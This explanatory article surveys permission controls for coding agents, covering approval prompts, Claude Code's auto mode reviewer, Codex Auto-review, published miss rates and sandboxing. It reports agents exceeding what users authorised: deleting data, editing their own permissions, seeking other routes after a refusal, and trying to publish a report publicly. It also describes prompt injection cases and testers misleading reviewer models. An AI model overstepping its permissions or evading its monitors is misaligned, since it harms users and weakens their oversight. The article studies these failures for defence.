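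The study is small, and it measured which permissions people chose more than whether they recognised an attack. But narrow permissions don't depend entirely on people paying attention. In recordings of 50 real work sessions, the team counted 291 points where an agent exceeded what the user had allowed. A conventional "always allow" would have allowed them all, while ConLeash flagged 278. The team counted them using its own definition of a permission's limits, which favours its tool. ConLeash also relies on a language model to classify each action, so it shares some of the weaknesses of other model-based checks. Each call took 4.69 seconds in the team's tests.

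A product could instead infer permissions from what people have approved before. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approval as a preference, because the user may have been tired or in a hurry. The testers' behaviour after fifty prompts supports this advice, since a system trained on those clicks would treat people as willing to run almost anything.

Refusals can also be too narrow. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from Codex. Codex then stopped asking and carried on in another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusal. It is often useful for an agent to look for a safer route after a refusal, but with injected text this is a risk, because the model may propose another command that serves the same end. Salerno and colleagues want prompts to let people choose between refusing one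 action and ruling out the whole approach. The second option would be more useful to a developer who has just noticed something suspicious, who would otherwise have to catch every later version too.

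## Claude Code and Codex: a second model as approver

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI stopped relying on users to answer most approval prompts. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review send approval requests to a reviewer model instead, as do VS Code's Assisted permissions and Cursor's Auto-review mode. This avoids the fatigue users feel after fifty prompts, but the reviewer model also makes mistakes. How much harm a mistake can do depends on the product, because Codex normally keeps its agent in a sandbox, while Claude Code leaves it to the user to turn one on.

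### From preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a research preview for Team plan customers. Anthropic opened it to all users on 10 July and began making it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. Enterprise customers, and developers who used Claude through its API or a cloud provider, still had to turn it on, which gave administrators time to review the change.

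By November, Enterprise customers also had auto mode by default. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode on every plan and provider from version 2.1.283. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes the same default in version 2.1.322, as of 12 November. Sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in Manual mode, where a person approves most actions. So do automated runs with no person at the keyboard. Administrators can turn auto mode off, and users who had already chosen another default generally keep it.

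A project's own settings can't switch a Claude Code session into auto mode or turn off all the checks. This prevents the kind of attack used on Copilot in 2025, which planted a line in a project's settings file.

Anthropic is extending the idea to other products. On 22 October it announced that, from the following week, most Claude apps would start new sessions in auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organizations. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* describes a beta service in which a model can also approve routine code changes before a team merges them.

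### What the reviewer sees

Auto mode checks both what the agent reads and what it does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an input detector first scans file contents, web pages, command output and other tool results. If something looks like injected text, the detector leaves it in place and adds a warning telling the agent to distrust it and return to the user's request. The agent still reads the injected text, so its own resistance matters. The article doesn't report how often the detector catches an injection.

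When the agent proposes an action, Claude Code handles it in a fixed order:

1. The user's own rules come first. They can allow an action, forbid it or require human confirmation.
2. Claude Code allows reading and ordinary edits to project files without review.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project.

Edits to files on a protected list go to the reviewer even if one of the user's rules allows them. By default, the reviewer is also instructed to stop the agent from changing its own permissions, which was possible in both Copilot and Kiro. Kiro 1.0 is stricter because it blocks such edits with fixed code instead of leaving the decision to a model. If a symbolic link with an innocent name leads to a protected file, Claude Code asks the user.

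The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the reviewer to a bad decision, for instance by stating that the user had already agreed. It also removes tool results because they can contain injected text. In Anthropic's example, a file contains an instruction to send the project's access keys to an outside address, and the agent proposes to do so. The reviewer never sees the file, but it can refuse because the proposed call would upload secrets to a place the user never mentioned.

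The separation is incomplete because the reviewer now also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. A developer should therefore read that file before starting work on a stranger's project.

Withholding tool results also leaves the reviewer with less information. If the agent wants to cancel a job on a shared cluster and the user never gave the job's name, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this in return for better protection against injection. When it tried showing the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool results, the reviewer did worse on a set of cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. A version that saw only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

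Since then, Anthropic has used ordinary code to give the reviewer some of the missing facts, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent for them. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs Git's status command itself and shows the reviewer what would be lost. It also shows the reviewer whether the destination is public before the agent publishes code.

### A fast check followed by a slower one

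The reviewer first gives a quick yes or no, and is instructed to block the action if in doubt. Most actions pass and run at once. If the answer is no, the reviewer looks at the same material again and reasons about it before giving a second answer.

Anthropic tested this in March 2026 on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. The quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two checks together blocked 0.4%.

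The slower check also makes the reviewer less safe, because it can only release actions that the quick check has stopped. On 1,000 synthetic data thefts, it raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%, releasing about 39 thefts that the quick check had caught. On real cases of overreach, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. The slower check is probably still worth having, because a reviewer that blocked one harmless action in twelve would send many users back to running with no checks.

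After a block, the agent receives the rule it broke and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the refusal. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user sees approval prompts again. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action. The pause limits how many variations of a harmful command an agent can try before a person notices.

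An automated run usually has no person available to step in. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit. Now it blocks the action and lets the agent continue, which is more convenient but removes a useful stopping point.

Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the reviewer should block attempts to publish code until the user lifts the restriction. But the reviewer finds this instruction by rereading the conversation each time, and it can disappear when Claude Code compresses a long conversation into a summary. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for any limit that must hold, because fixed code enforces such rules.

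### Anthropic's own results

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, of which the reviewer missed about nine, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later. Overreach that nobody noticed could be easier or harder for a model to catch.

Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number". In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not asked it to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

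These are mistakes by an agent trying to help. Anthropic tuned the reviewer mainly for such cases because it had real examples of them, though a block works equally well against an agent following injected text. The synthetic examples of data theft are closer to what an attacker would want.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer under more hostile conditions. In a two-week trial, it inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the project and rules for handling data. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those the original version had missed, but let through about 2% of those the original had caught.

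Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These figures include the attacks Anthropic had used to improve the reviewer, which could make the improvement look larger than it is, but probably not by much. If the reviewer had started at 12% on the unseen attacks alone, the reported changes would have lowered its miss rate to about 7.8%. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks, and it warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo wrote the attacks to find weak points.

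Anthropic's comparison of production sessions draws on people's real work, unlike the study of 1,053 testers. It covers sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

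This is encouraging but doesn't prove that auto mode caused the difference. Auto mode was still optional, so the people who chose it may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the two modes would have had the same rate of serious harm per session. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates or the number of sessions. Also, most of these harms may not have involved an attacker.

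In March, Anthropic said auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action. It also called the mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". When it made auto mode the default in August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but many people who get the default will never read that advice.

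### An independent test with an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable result. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 routine maintenance requests to delete old code branches, cancel cluster jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. Each request had a definite correct answer but left room for error. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a cluster where other people's jobs had similar names.

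The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. The researchers had a stronger Claude model compare each action with the list of targets the user had authorised. A person who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44.

| | Unsafe actions | Let through | Miss rate | Harmless actions | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer judged the action | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 69 | 22 |
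| File edit in the project, no review | 51 | 51 | 100% | 42 | 0 |
| All actions | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 111 | 22 |

Ji and colleagues say their 81% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%. One difference is that Anthropic collected overreach from ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

They also counted edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review because Anthropic reasons that a developer can inspect and reverse them with Git. But in the test, some project files recorded the state of the cluster and the storage system, and the agent often edited them directly when it couldn't find the proper command. Removing an entry from one of these files counted as deleting the real object. With most real cloud storage, editing a local list deletes nothing, and the agent would need to run a command or make a network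 request, which the reviewer does see. This part of the result is therefore relevant mainly to projects whose files control live systems.

That still leaves a miss rate of 70.3% on the actions the reviewer judged. This may be partly because the reviewer doesn't see tool results. Without the list of jobs, for example, it would have difficulty identifying whose job the agent is cancelling.

Two of the test's tasks closely resemble requests that Anthropic's article had used as examples of what auto mode would block, cancelling a job and cleaning up old branches, so the test can't simply be dismissed as artificial. The reviewer let through 15 of the 30 unsafe actions it judged in the job task and 17 of the 22 in the branch task. Across all 128 tasks, the same model completed 38 safely with no reviewer and 42 with auto mode.

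Ji and colleagues did not test prompt injection, so their 81% figure is not the chance that an injected command gets through. They also tested a version of the reviewer from the spring. Anthropic's current rules specifically cover agents that affect other users' jobs on a shared cluster, and the reviewer may do better now.

### Codex: reviewing requests to leave the sandbox

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. By default, the Codex agent can read files, edit the project and run commands inside a sandbox without network access. It must ask before doing anything the sandbox forbids, such as contacting a website or editing a file elsewhere on the machine. Auto-review sends that request to a second Codex agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it changes the approver without changing the limits.

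Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Denied by the reviewer | 7 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
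| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. With Auto-review, only three did, a 240-fold reduction, in line with OpenAI's general estimate of about 200-fold. Most of the reduction comes from the reviewer, but the sandbox limited the requests it had to review to 720.

The reviewer's 99% approval rate, like the 97% rate of Claude Code's users, doesn't show whether the decisions were right. OpenAI's finding that the reviewer catches 90.3% of synthetic overreach allows a rough estimate of its wrong approvals. If all seven denials were justified and the same catch rate applied to real work, the reviewer would have wrongly approved slightly less than one dangerous request in the 10,000 actions, or about 75 in a million. The real number could be quite different, since OpenAI measured the catch rate on invented cases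 and the mix of actions varies between companies.

OpenAI's reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's. It receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, so it could check who owns a job before approving the job's cancellation. However, it reads some of the same untrusted material as the agent. Anthropic's comparison favoured hiding that material from the reviewer, but it used Anthropic's own reviewer and test cases, so it doesn't show which design is better for Codex.

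With each denial, the agent receives a reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route. In OpenAI's internal use, the agent found an acceptable alternative more than half the time. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

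### OpenAI's own results

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When they added destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate dropped to 90.2%. They say the reviewer mostly allowed the extra cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. But a developer who loses a day's work to a deletion might consider it serious enough to block.

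The reviewer caught 90.3% of cases in the overreach tests, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. The reviewer in all these tests was GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. OpenAI found that stronger models were better at recognising risk and working out what the user wanted, so newer reviewers could well improve on these figures.

The 99.3% catch rate also applies only to requests that reach the reviewer, not to harm an agent can do without asking for approval. This may be one reason Trajectory Labs still measured a 5.83% attack success rate against Codex with Auto-review on.

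Testers have misled both companies' reviewer models into approving actions they should have blocked. OpenAI says it is fixing the cases it found, but doesn't expect such systems to become "a source of deterministic guarantees". It also says that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

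### What a sandbox adds

A person and a reviewer model both have to use the request to predict what an action will do. Their approval doesn't limit what the action can do once it runs. According to Anthropic's security guide, a shell command that the user approves in Manual mode can write anywhere the user's account can.

A sandbox restricts a command while it runs. In Zhong and colleagues' example of a build command with a malicious dependency, a sandbox that blocked network access would stop the program from sending the private key directly to the attacker's server, even though the approver had not detected the threat.

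The sandbox also makes security less dependent on the reviewer. In OpenAI's illustration, injected text that takes over the agent during one of the 9,280 unreviewed actions still can't make a confined command contact an outside server. In Claude Code without a sandbox, a harmful shell command that the reviewer wrongly allows runs with the developer's full access. Anthropic made auto mode the default but not the sandbox, so many users have only the reviewer. Anthropic explains that sandboxes take a lot of upkeep, because users have to configure each new capability and because work that needs the network or the wider machine breaks the isolation.

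Claude Code can now combine a reviewer model with a sandbox. Commands in the sandbox have no network access by default. When a command needs a website, the agent has to name the site, and the reviewer judges the site and the command together. Approval opens the site for that command only, and fixed code checks every connection against the list of allowed sites. Even if the reviewer wrongly approves a command, the command can't contact a site that isn't on the list. In Codex, an approved command can run outside the sandbox, so a wrong approval may do more harm.

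A sandbox enforces permissions without considering what the user wants. An agent that may write to the project can delete every file in it, and the sandbox treats data theft through a permitted site the same as a normal upload. Anthropic describes an incident at the company in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode's reviewer blocked the attempt. A sandbox that allowed connections to that site, as many developers' sandboxes must, would have permitted it.

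OpenAI advises users who get too many review requests to adjust the sandbox, for example by adding a specific folder that the agent may write to, before they loosen the reviewer's policy. It warns against approving every command that starts with "python", which a sizeable minority of its own staff had done. One configuration file permanently approved a command that starts Codex with its protections off.

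OpenAI has taken some of these choices away from its own employees. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a network policy that permits expected sites, blocks known bad ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Codex keeps its login credentials in the operating system's secure store. Administrators also require the sandbox, so an employee who is tired of waiting for approvals can't switch to Full Access.
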